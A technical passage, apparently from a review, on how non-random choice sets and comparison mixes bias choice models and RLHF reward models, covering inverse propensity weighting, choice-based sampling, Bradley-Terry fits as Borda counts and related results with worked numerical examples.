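Weighted regression is the method most similar to the combined correction for choice models. It did best when only the propensities were right, but with both models wrong its error was nearly twice that of unweighted regression. The classical estimator failed badly because a few people had tiny estimated propensities and therefore enormous weights. More data didn't help, and with wrong propensities the error of IPW alone rose from 8.35 in samples of 200 to 12.10 in samples of 1,000. Kang and Schafer chose a setting with good predictors and some very small propensities,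 which favors regression, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. But set propensities are products of many uncertain factors, so very small values are likely.

### The simulated test

Tomlinson and colleagues used a simulation with 20 items to show how the corrections affect choice models. They ran 16 trials of 10,000 samples each, then repeated this with progressively stronger confounding. They used four models: a plain logit, a logit with chooser covariates, a model with context effects, and a model with both covariates and context effects. The last model matched how they had generated the data.

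With IPW, the other three models lost the false advantage that stronger confounding had given them on confounded test sets, but they predicted random sets better. This trade-off is expected from Theorem 4, since the weights make a misspecified model fit random sets as well as it can, even if it then fits the logged sets less well. An engineer who looked only at ordinary held-out accuracy would conclude that IPW had made the models worse.

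The model with both covariates and context effects predicted choices from random sets well without weights. This agrees with Freedman and Berk. Their paper *Weighting Regressions by Propensity Scores* found that weighting is likely to add random error and can sometimes add bias, and it recommends that researchers with a good causal model fit it unweighted. But it is hard to know that a model is good. In the simulation, the covariates captured people's tastes because the researchers had built the choosers that way. They then applied the corrections to real data, including hotel searches on Expedia.

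### Matching, instruments and several markets

In their discussion, Tomlinson and colleagues suggest two other tools from causal inference that they had not tried, matching and instrumental variables. Matching compares people who are alike but received different treatments. When there are many treatments, *Matching Estimators for Causal Effects of Multiple Treatments* (2018) treats two people as comparable if they had similar probabilities of receiving each one. If each possible choice set is a treatment, choice sets drawn from 20 items would require more than a million probabilities per person. Nobody appears to have tried matching on choice sets, and it would probably first require the shortcuts for estimating propensities.

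An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. For choice sets, this would be a variable that affects which options people get but not how much they like them. Economists have used such variables, mostly when the data don't include the choice sets. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) lists their use, combined with variables that affect preferences but not choice sets, among the established approaches.

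Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, used two instruments to study kidney dialysis in California. Clinics there can turn patients away, so a patient's real choice set is the clinics willing to admit them, which nobody records. The first instrument is whether a clinic has more patients than usual. A temporary rush makes the clinic less likely to admit a new patient, but it shouldn't change how much the patient would like to go there. The second is distance, which matters a great deal to someone who needs treatment three times a week. The researchers assume that it doesn't affect whether the clinic admits the patient.

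They prove that their model needs both instruments, unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions about preferences or about how choice sets form. But it allows unrecorded traits to influence both a patient's tastes and the clinics' decisions, a situation in which IPW and regression fail. They estimate that patients had only a 59.1% chance of getting into their first choice. Ignoring the refusals would make the largest clinics wrongly appear the most desirable. Computation was still difficult, because even a handful of clinics can form many choice sets.

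Recommender data pose a different problem because they record the choice sets but not why each set was shown. The closest attempt at a correction for such data is *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022), which used an experimental treatment to create about two dozen instruments. But these concerned an item's position in a list of suggested contacts, not which items were on the list.

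Repeated choices offer another way to do without rich covariates. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) recovers preferences and hidden choice sets together from several choices by the same people. It allows the two to be related even among people with the same covariates, but assumes that each person's choice set stays the same over time. *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* (2023) addresses a market-level version of the problem, in which firms launch products where they expect demand. It corrects for this by estimating the probabilities of entry first and then demand.

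Wang shows that comparing several markets can reveal the propensities themselves. The method assumes that each person has a fixed ranking, that the platform picks feeds using only its prediction of what the person would order from them, and that it follows the same rule everywhere. In the food-delivery example, 45% of all users saw the longer feed and ordered from the first sushi restaurant, while 5% saw it and ordered pizza. Let u and v be the inverse propensities of these two kinds of user. Weighting by them must bring back the whole population, so

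0.45u + 0.05v = 1.

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Now suppose that the platform also operates in a second city, where 80% of users are sushi lovers. There the two figures would be 72% and 2%, which gives

0.72u + 0.02v = 1.

The only solution is u = 10/9 and v = 10. The platform therefore shows the longer feed to 90% of sushi lovers and 10% of pizza lovers, and an analyst can work this out without knowing anything about individual users. The cities need to differ in taste, or the second equation would repeat the first. Wang notes that the method would also fail if the platform deliberately used different rules in different markets, for example as part of an experiment.

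## The view that conditioning on the options shown is enough

Freedman and Berk's advice to fit a good causal model without weights matches the standard position in econometrics and in most theory of reward learning. On this view, an analyst who knows which options each chooser saw can ignore how those options were selected. Non-random choice sets are then harmless, and reweighting them wastes data. Economists who hold this view have also worked out in detail when it does not apply.

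### Why the assignment mechanism drops out

This view goes back to McFadden's 1974 paper on the logit model. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* describes the tradition that followed as assuming that the analyst observes each person's choice set and can therefore infer preferences from choices. On this view, someone who takes the bus when a car was also available reveals something about their preference between the two, whatever the reason both were available.

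Tomlinson and colleagues use the same reasoning for their regression result. The assignment term P(C | x) doesn't contain the preference parameters θ, so it doesn't affect which θ fits best. McFadden makes a parallel argument in the 1976 survey about the explanatory variables, whose distribution drops out of the likelihood when the sample is random. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore consistent if the model has the right form, the assignment mechanism uses only chance and the covariates x in the model, and the choice sets contain enough information to determine θ.

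This covers some mechanisms that look likely to cause bias. A developer can choose the next pair of responses because earlier answers left their order uncertain, since those answers are already on record. The assignment mechanism can even depend on θ itself, as when a shop stocks what most people like. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) points out that in that case, ignoring the assignment term loses some information about θ but causes no bias.

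### What the mix of comparisons does change

Suppose raters follow a Bradley-Terry model in which A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 80% of the time. The true gap in score is 0.69 between A and B and 1.39 between A and C. The table gives approximate standard errors for the gaps estimated from 900 comparisons. In the last row, the analyst weights the lopsided data so that each pair counts equally.

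| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | Standard error, A–B gap | Standard error, A–C gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 800, 50, 50 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 800, 50, 50, weighted | 0.15 | 0.24 |

All three estimates converge to the true gaps. With the lopsided mix, one gap is estimated more precisely and the other less precisely. Weighting only reduces precision, doubling the standard error of the A–B gap. Weighting generally doesn't improve precision when the model is right, because unweighted maximum likelihood is already the most precise of the standard estimators in large samples.

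The comparisons do have to connect the options. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the predicted choice within either pair. More comparisons within those pairs therefore can't show whether raters prefer A to C.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this reasoning to reward models. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The responses to a prompt may come from any joint distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ then satisfy

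‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here θ* stands for the true weights, n for the number of comparisons and c for a constant that doesn't depend on n. The matrix Σ is the average of the products of the feature differences between paired responses. The left-hand side is therefore the root mean square error in the estimated score gaps over the pairs that raters compared. This error shrinks as n grows, whichever pairs they compared.

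The choice of pairs affects how accurately each weight can be learned. Suppose the mean squared difference between paired responses is 1 for length and 0.01 for correctness, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The bound then allows an error ten times as large in the weight on correctness as in the weight on length. If paired responses never differ in correctness, the data contain no information about how much raters value it.

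In practice, shared features also connect the comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with a public chatbot ranking that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In typical data for reward models, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses form N/2 separate pairs. A reward model can link these pairs only through features of the text, usually a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Consistency then requires those features to contain whatever determines the score.

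Even a consistent reward model can lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number n of comparisons. Maximum likelihood can give a very high score to a response that won its only comparison, and a policy that maximizes the score will tend to pick responses overrated in this way. They propose subtracting a penalty from a policy's estimated value, with a larger penalty when the data cover the policy's responses poorly. With this penalty, the shortfall in the same example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They argue that the usual regularization term serves a similar purpose.

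On this view, choosing which pairs to compare is part of experimental design. If the model has the right form, a poor choice makes the estimates noisy or leaves some scores undetermined, but it does not bias the estimates. If the model is misspecified, the mix of comparisons also affects which scores the fit converges to.

### When the answer decides what enters the data

The argument fails if a record's chance of entering the data depends on the choice itself, as in onboard surveys of commuters. *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models* notes that researchers often deliberately sample people based on the option they chose, because one of the options is very rarely chosen.

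Suppose the earlier town, where 90% of commuters drive and 10% take the bus, has 10,000 commuters. Of the 2,000 who live near a bus stop, 30% take the bus, compared with 5% of the 8,000 who live farther away. A surveyor interviews 900 bus riders and 900 drivers, drawn at random from each group.

| | Drivers | Bus riders | Bus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, near a stop | 1,400 | 600 | 30% |
| Town, farther away | 7,600 | 400 | 5% |
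| Survey, near a stop | 140 | 540 | 79% |
| Survey, farther away | 760 | 360 | 32% |

The surveyor has fixed the choices and drawn the covariates at random, which reverses the usual order. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a record is now

P(x | i) = P_θ(i | x) · P(x) / P_θ(i),

where P_θ(i) is the share of the whole town that chooses i. This share depends on θ, so the denominator does not drop out, which is why ordinary fitting is generally inconsistent on such samples.

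Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, solved the problem by weighting each record by the chosen option's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Drivers get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and bus riders a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Near a stop, the survey's 140 drivers and 540 bus riders become 252 and 108, and the bus share returns to 30%. Farther away, the weighted counts are 1,368 drivers and 72 bus riders, a bus share of 5%. The method requires the town-wide shares, which might come from traffic counts or ticket sales. *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models* reports that existing logit programs needed only minor changes to use the method. The paper also confirms that ordinary fitting stays consistent when researchers sample groups at different rates based on their characteristics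 instead of their choices.

These weights correct for the chance that a choice, once made, enters the data, whereas the inverse propensities in IPW correct for the chance that a person saw the choice set.

In the special case of a logit model with a separate constant for each option, sampling people by what they chose biases only the constants. The surveyor interviewed 90% of the town's bus riders and 10% of its drivers, which multiplies the odds of taking the bus by 9 in both neighborhoods. The odds are still 8.1 times as high near a stop as farther away, just as in the whole town. An unweighted logit model therefore gets the effect of living near a stop right, at log 8.1 = 2.10, but its constant, which represents the general appeal of the bus, is too high by log 9 = 2.20. In general, sampling people who chose option i at rate sᵢ adds log sᵢ to that option's apparent utility, and the option's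 constant absorbs the error. Reward models have no such constants, so if a filter keeps records at a rate that depends on which response won, the shift ends up in the scores.

McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, used similar reasoning to let analysts construct the option sets themselves. A household may have thousands of homes to choose from, too many to include in a model. The analyst can keep the chosen home and one other drawn at random, and fit a logit model to these pairs. This works because the same pair would have been equally likely if the household had chosen the other home.

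Other ways of drawing the second home require a correction. Suppose one district has 10 homes and another has 1,000, all equally attractive, and the analyst always draws the second home from the district the household didn't choose. Every pair contains one home from each district, and the chosen home is in the large district 99% of the time. An uncorrected fit would make homes in the large district look 100 times as attractive as homes in the small one. McFadden's correction adds log π(D | j) to the utility of each home j, where π(D | j) is the probability of drawing the set D if the household had chosen j. A separate constant for each district could also absorb the error. Both estimating from pairs and applying the correction rely on IIA.

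### Choice sets that nobody recorded

Everything so far requires the analyst to know at least part of the choice set, but the data often show only which options were available. A shopper may not have noticed most of the products on a shelf, and a hospital patient in England may have heard about only a few of the hospitals a doctor could have suggested.

Most analysts then assume that everyone chose from the full list. Crawford and colleagues simulated the effect of this assumption with 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. When 10% of the people had one option missing at random, a logit model underestimated the effect of the options' measured quality by 11%. When 30% had only two options, it underestimated the effect by 57%. A person who picks the second-best option because the best is missing looks like someone who doesn't care much about quality. Letting tastes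 vary between people did not remove the bias. This bias is not confounding, because the missing options had nothing to do with anyone's tastes.

Manski proposed the main remedy in 1977. It splits a choice into two stages, forming a set and then choosing from it:

P(i) = Σ P(i | C) · P(C), summing over every set C that contains i.

If 60% of shoppers notice both tea and coffee and pick tea half the time, while the other 40% never notice the tea, tea's share is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. But tea would also have a 30% share if everyone noticed both and 70% preferred coffee. Researchers can't tell these two explanations apart from choice shares alone, so they long relied on instruments or on extra data about what people noticed.

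Crawford and colleagues describe how Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way around this. In a standard choice model where everyone considers every option, a one-dollar increase in the price of plan A moves as many customers to plan B as a one-dollar increase in B's price moves to A. Now suppose people are already on plan A and look at alternatives only when it becomes expensive. Raising A's price then moves customers to B, but many of A's customers never notice a change in B's price. Researchers can use the size of such asymmetries to infer how often people consider each option. The two-stage model is still hard to estimate because there are so many possible sets of options, and Abaluck and Adams-Prassl limited their estimates to ten products.

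In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less. They require only a minimum size for each person's set and allow the sets to depend on tastes in any way. If there are three options and everyone considers at least two, nobody picks their least favorite. An option that 30% of people choose is therefore the least favorite of at most 70%. Combining many such inequalities gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. They applied this method to households' choices of car insurance deductibles. Earlier studies had reported implausibly strong risk aversion, but these data are consistent with low risk aversion if households considered different sets of deductibles. This explanation requires that more than three-quarters of households considered less than the full list.

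A third approach builds on McFadden's result that a logit model can be estimated using only part of a choice set. Crawford and colleagues suggested using each customer's past purchases, which must have been available to that customer. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, found a flaw in how they had applied McFadden's result, and Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accepted the point in their *Correction*. Suppose a customer buys product 1 and then product 2. The original method compared this sequence with all four that the two products allow, including buying product 1 twice. But a customer who had bought product 1 twice would have had only that product in their history, and so would have received a different comparison set. The comparison set therefore depended on which of these sequences the customer chose. The simplest fix is to compare only the two possible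 orders of purchase. In simulations by Crawford and colleagues, the mistake had made little practical difference.

Past purchases also provide a test for wrongly specified sets. If a large set and a smaller one are both valid for a logit model, they should give the same estimates apart from noise. Crawford and colleagues applied this test to chocolate bar purchases. The average price coefficient was −1.74 assuming everyone considered every bar, and −0.60 assuming people considered only what they had bought in the previous year. For 65.8% of the sample, the price coefficients estimated from the full list and from all past purchases differed significantly at the 1% level. A failure of IIA could also cause such differences, so they don't prove that the larger set was wrong.

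A choice set can also be too small. *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, by DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz, presents a test for cases in which the analyst has lumped relevant alternatives into a catch-all option such as "buy something else". The test doesn't require data on which of those alternatives people chose.

### The premise in dispute

Crawford and colleagues distinguish between choice sets that the analyst doesn't observe and choice sets whose assignment depends on unrecorded tastes. Either problem can occur without the other. In their simulation, options disappeared at random, but the analyst didn't know which ones. A recommender's log shows exactly what each user saw, but the selection may reflect the user's tastes. The dialysis data from California had both problems. In comparisons of chatbot responses, the record normally contains both texts,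 so the remaining concern is how they were assigned to raters.

Most methods for unobserved choice sets assume that the sets don't depend on unrecorded tastes, and Crawford and colleagues limit their survey to this case. The assumption can fail. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that the same unrecorded traits, such as a shortage of cash, may determine both what people want and what is available to them. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* found that preferences and choice sets were correlated in supermarket scanner data, which can bias estimates of how strongly buyers respond to prices.

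In a logit model, the assumption is that the random part of utility follows the same distribution whichever set a person sees. Sun and colleagues state the equivalent assumption for reward models. Each rater has personal biases towards some responses, and the difference in bias between two responses must follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. The assumption fails if people who love poetry are more likely to be shown poems, because their biases will then favor the poems on average.

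A good fit doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset, unweighted fitting recovers them for the pairs that people compared, however often each pair appears. But the paper defines those preferences as the choice probabilities in the data, which depend on who saw each pair. In the pet example, a Bradley-Terry model perfectly fits the records of people who saw only a cat and a dog, but it reproduces the confounded share of 50% instead of the true 62.5%.

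People on both sides accept the algebra of the likelihood. Those who argue that confounding is a problem reject the assumption that the model captures every difference between choosers that affects both the options they see and the choices they make.

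## The view that the mix of comparisons defines the answer

Even if every rater has the same chance of seeing every pair, the selection of pairs can change a reward model. People may disagree, or they may not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A single set of scores then can't match all the observed shares, so the fitted scores are a compromise that comes closest on the most common pairs. On a third view, the data therefore contain no single correct reward for a correction to recover. The reward depends on the comparison distribution, so anyone who reweights the comparisons is choosing what to estimate.

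### One population, two rankings

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and D. Among them, 19 in 35 always pick A. The other 16 in 35 pick A over D one time in 8 and A over B one time in 64. Everyone picks B over D nine times in 10. Each person's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model. For the second group, the odds against A are 7 to 1 in comparisons with D and 63 to 1 in comparisons with B, which agrees with odds of 9 to 1 for B over D. For the first group, A's score is far above the others.

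In the whole population, A beats B with probability 19/35 + (16/35 × 1/64) = 0.55, A beats D with probability 19/35 + (16/35 × 1/8) = 0.60, and B beats D with probability 0.90. No Bradley-Terry scores match all three probabilities. The odds are 11 to 9 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over D, which would imply odds of 11 to 1 for A over D, but the actual odds are 3 to 2.

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores so that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If w_AB is the number of comparisons between A and B, and so on, the conditions for A and B are

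w_AB · σ(r_A − r_B) + w_AD · σ(r_A − r_D) = 0.55 w_AB + 0.60 w_AD

w_AB · σ(r_B − r_A) + w_BD · σ(r_B − r_D) = 0.45 w_AB + 0.90 w_BD.

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 115 times and B wins 135 times. If A's score were at least as high as B's, the model would predict at least as many wins for A as for B. The fit must therefore rank B above A.

Now let A–B pairs be k times as common as each of the other two pairs. At the point where the ranking changes, A and B have equal scores. The model then predicts that each wins half of their comparisons with each other and the same share s of their comparisons with D, so

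0.5k + s = 0.55k + 0.60 and 0.5k + s = 0.45k + 0.90.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.1k = 0.3, so the ranking changes at k = 3, where s is 0.75. If A–B pairs are more than three times as common as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A above B. The table sets D's score to zero.

| Mix of A–B, A–D and B–D pairs | Score of A | Score of B | A beats B | A beats D | B beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
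| True shares | | | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| Fit to 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 43% | 72% | 78% |
| Fit to 3 : 1 : 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Fit to 6 : 1 : 1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 52% | 76% | 74% |

The raters are the same in every row, and more data wouldn't change any of these fits. IPW as Tomlinson and colleagues use it would give the 1 : 1 : 1 row, because it weights the data as if the choice sets had been drawn uniformly from those available. A developer who mainly wants to know whether people prefer A to B would do better with 6 : 1 : 1.

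### What the loss averages

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a pair in which the real share is p and the model predicts q, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence over the comparison distribution. The mix of pairs therefore determines how much each mismatch counts. In the example, changing the mix from equal numbers to 6 : 1 : 1 reduces the divergence on the A–B pair from 0.030 to 0.001, but increases it on the B–D pair from 0.052 to 0.080.

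If some set of scores matches every pair, as econometricians usually assume, all the divergences can be zero at once and the mix of comparisons doesn't matter. Pukdee and colleagues show that such scores exist whenever the winning and losing responses in the data are independent of each other for a given prompt. Suppose the winners come from a good model that writes A, B and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the losers come from a bad model that writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A beats B in 18% of the records and loses to it in 3%, so its odds of winning are 6 to 1. Each response's score is the log of its probability under the good model divided by its probability under the bad one. A scores log 6 = 1.79 and B scores 0, and the difference between them is the log of the 6 to 1 odds.

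Independence can fail, for example if someone makes the better response by editing the worse one. The Bradley-Terry model may still fit such data, but Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign. They also simulated choices that no Bradley-Terry model could match. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came closer to the best available compromise, with the typical error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted shares were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct.

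Their analysis also identifies two properties that make a reward model easier to learn from limited data. One is the margin, which is the gap in score between two responses. When the margin is wide, a moderate error in the scores won't reverse their order. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the intended use. Connectivity is low when two candidate scoring functions disagree about the responses the developer cares about but make almost the same predictions for every pair in the data, because the comparisons then provide little evidence for choosing between them.

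To test this on real data, the researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, after replacing its labels with those of a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
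| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, whereas the test pairs cover general requests. SHP has the narrowest margin but much higher connectivity, and it gives better accuracy than both safety datasets. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity and still slightly outperforms HH-RLHF. The four datasets also differ in their texts and raters, so the table can't isolate the effect of the pairs. But it shows that a dataset's connectivity depends on what the developer wants the reward model for.

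### The fit as a voting rule

Voting theory gives another description of the compromise. The Borda count scores a candidate by how often voters prefer it to a rival picked at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. They assumed that raters compare uniformly random pairs, that the data are unlimited and that each response can have any score.

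They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes little difference to most users but harms those who need the grant.

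*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a version of the theorem in which some responses can be more common than others, as long as both responses in a pair come independently from the same pool. The proof again sets predicted wins equal to actual wins. For each response y and a random rival z from the pool,

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The right-hand side depends on y only through its score and increases with that score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

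This also reproduces the result for A, B and D. If A and B are each k times as common in the pool as D, and a response ties with itself, A's Borda count is proportional to 1.05k + 0.6 and B's to 0.95k + 0.9. The two are equal at k = 3.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Over all the pairs, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count. But three of the five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins if green is not among the options.

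A small change to the pool can reverse the learned ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider two equally large groups and three responses. The responses have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for one group and 3, 9 and 4 for the other, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the pool and the other two are equally common, the fitted model ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. The researchers stress that this happens even with unlimited data that covers every pair.

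They found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated party groups as the types of people and estimated how much each group favored each of the four possible answers. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the rival changed which answer had the highest Borda count. The researchers derived these comparisons from the real survey data with a choice model, rather than collecting them from respondents.

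The mix of pairs can also affect how much each rater's opinions count. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyzes a case where raters value features such as length or accuracy differently, and the differences in these features between paired responses are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights in which less certain raters count for more. A rater's influence is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the probability that the rater picks a given response. Someone who splits 50–50 on typical pairs has an influence of 0.25, while someone who splits 90–10 has 0.09. If the pairs are harder to tell apart, more raters are close to 50–50, so their influence is more equal.

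### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often word the same answer in many ways, which can accidentally change the mix of comparisons. Suppose A and B are each four times as common in the pool as D, so A ranks first. Another model then adds a reworded version of D that is as common as the original. A and B are now each only twice as common as the two versions of D combined, which is below the threshold of three. B therefore moves ahead of A, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

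In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response hardly changes any of the scores. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust and propose a weighted fit that is. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, w(y) · w(y′).

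For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The effect on the scores shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

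The researchers also tried the method on descriptions of Paris that a language model wrote and rated. The model played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but descriptions focused on art did after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores for both datasets. The researchers constructed this case deliberately and don't claim to know how common the problem is.

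These weights correct for how crowded a region of possible responses is, whereas inverse propensities correct for who saw a pair. Procaccia and colleagues show that their objective approximates the one they would get if the data covered the whole space evenly. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that what counts as even depends on how the developer turns text into points, measures distance and draws the boundaries of the space. The weights prevent accidental copies from deciding the answer, but the developer still has to choose a comparison distribution.

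### How much the mix can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The researchers look for the population that maximizes this ratio.

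Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. RLHF does worse than the limit, but its distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 5.5, if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool and the final policy can produce any response.

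The usual restriction that keeps the policy close to a reference model can make the loss far larger. In one construction by Gölz and colleagues, β is 4.6. For 95% of users, response c has a utility of 1, a has 0.22 and b has 0. For the other 5%, b has a utility of 1 and the other two have 0. In the comparison data, c is 99 times as common as either a or b, so nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their comparisons with c. Because the minority strongly favors b, b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 5.0%. The fit therefore scores b above a, even though people would choose a over b about 70% of the time and a's average utility is 0.21, compared with 0.05 for b.

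This does no harm if the policy is free to write c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never writes c, the policy is effectively limited to a and b, and RLHF moves it towards b. The distortion in such examples grows exponentially as β increases.

Gölz and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for some populations if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently from one pool. Independent draws give every response the same mix of rivals, but with correlated draws, one response may face mostly weak rivals while another faces mostly strong ones. The researchers note that this is a concern for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes and gives extra comparisons to new and highly ranked models. Their proofs use constructed worst cases, which don't indicate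 how large the distortion is with typical raters.

### When raters don't notice the difference

The conflicts between pairs described so far come from disagreement between people. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that they can also arise when everyone would agree after careful thought. A rater may choose each of two responses half the time because they are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true gap in reward multiplied by an attention factor, which can differ from pair to pair, plus a default term for things like layout or order.

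If raters are equally sensitive to reward differences in every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly and the scores are only stretched or compressed. If their sensitivity varies, the scores can be in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so the better response wins 60%, 60% and 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, the fit ranks B above A because B has 1.28 expected wins for every two comparisons, one with each rival, while A has 1.20.

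Comparing A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs would restore the correct order. In this example, the responses have true rewards that don't depend on the comparisons, and a bad mix of comparisons leads to an error about them. But we can't tell this from the choices alone. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are adjusted.

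One can test whether any single set of scores fits a dataset. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a loop must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In Xing's example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no single set of scores fits exactly.

Xing applied a test of this kind to 15,001 public votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs among 32 models, after leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of their variation. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

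The misfit is therefore real but small. The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence became weaker (p = 0.06). Uneven attention could explain the misfit, but so could disagreement between users, since the votes cover many users and prompts. The test also concerns whole models, and averaging over thousands of prompts could hide much larger conflicts between individual responses. Most preference datasets can't reveal these conflicts because raters compare each pair only once or a few times.

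### What doesn't depend on the mix

The claim that no reward exists apart from a comparison distribution is too strong if it means that people's preferences are undefined without one. In the first example, 55% of the population prefers A to B however often that pair comes up. Confounding is therefore still an error on this view. In the pet example, the dog's true share was 62.5%, and the observed 50% is wrong whichever target is chosen.

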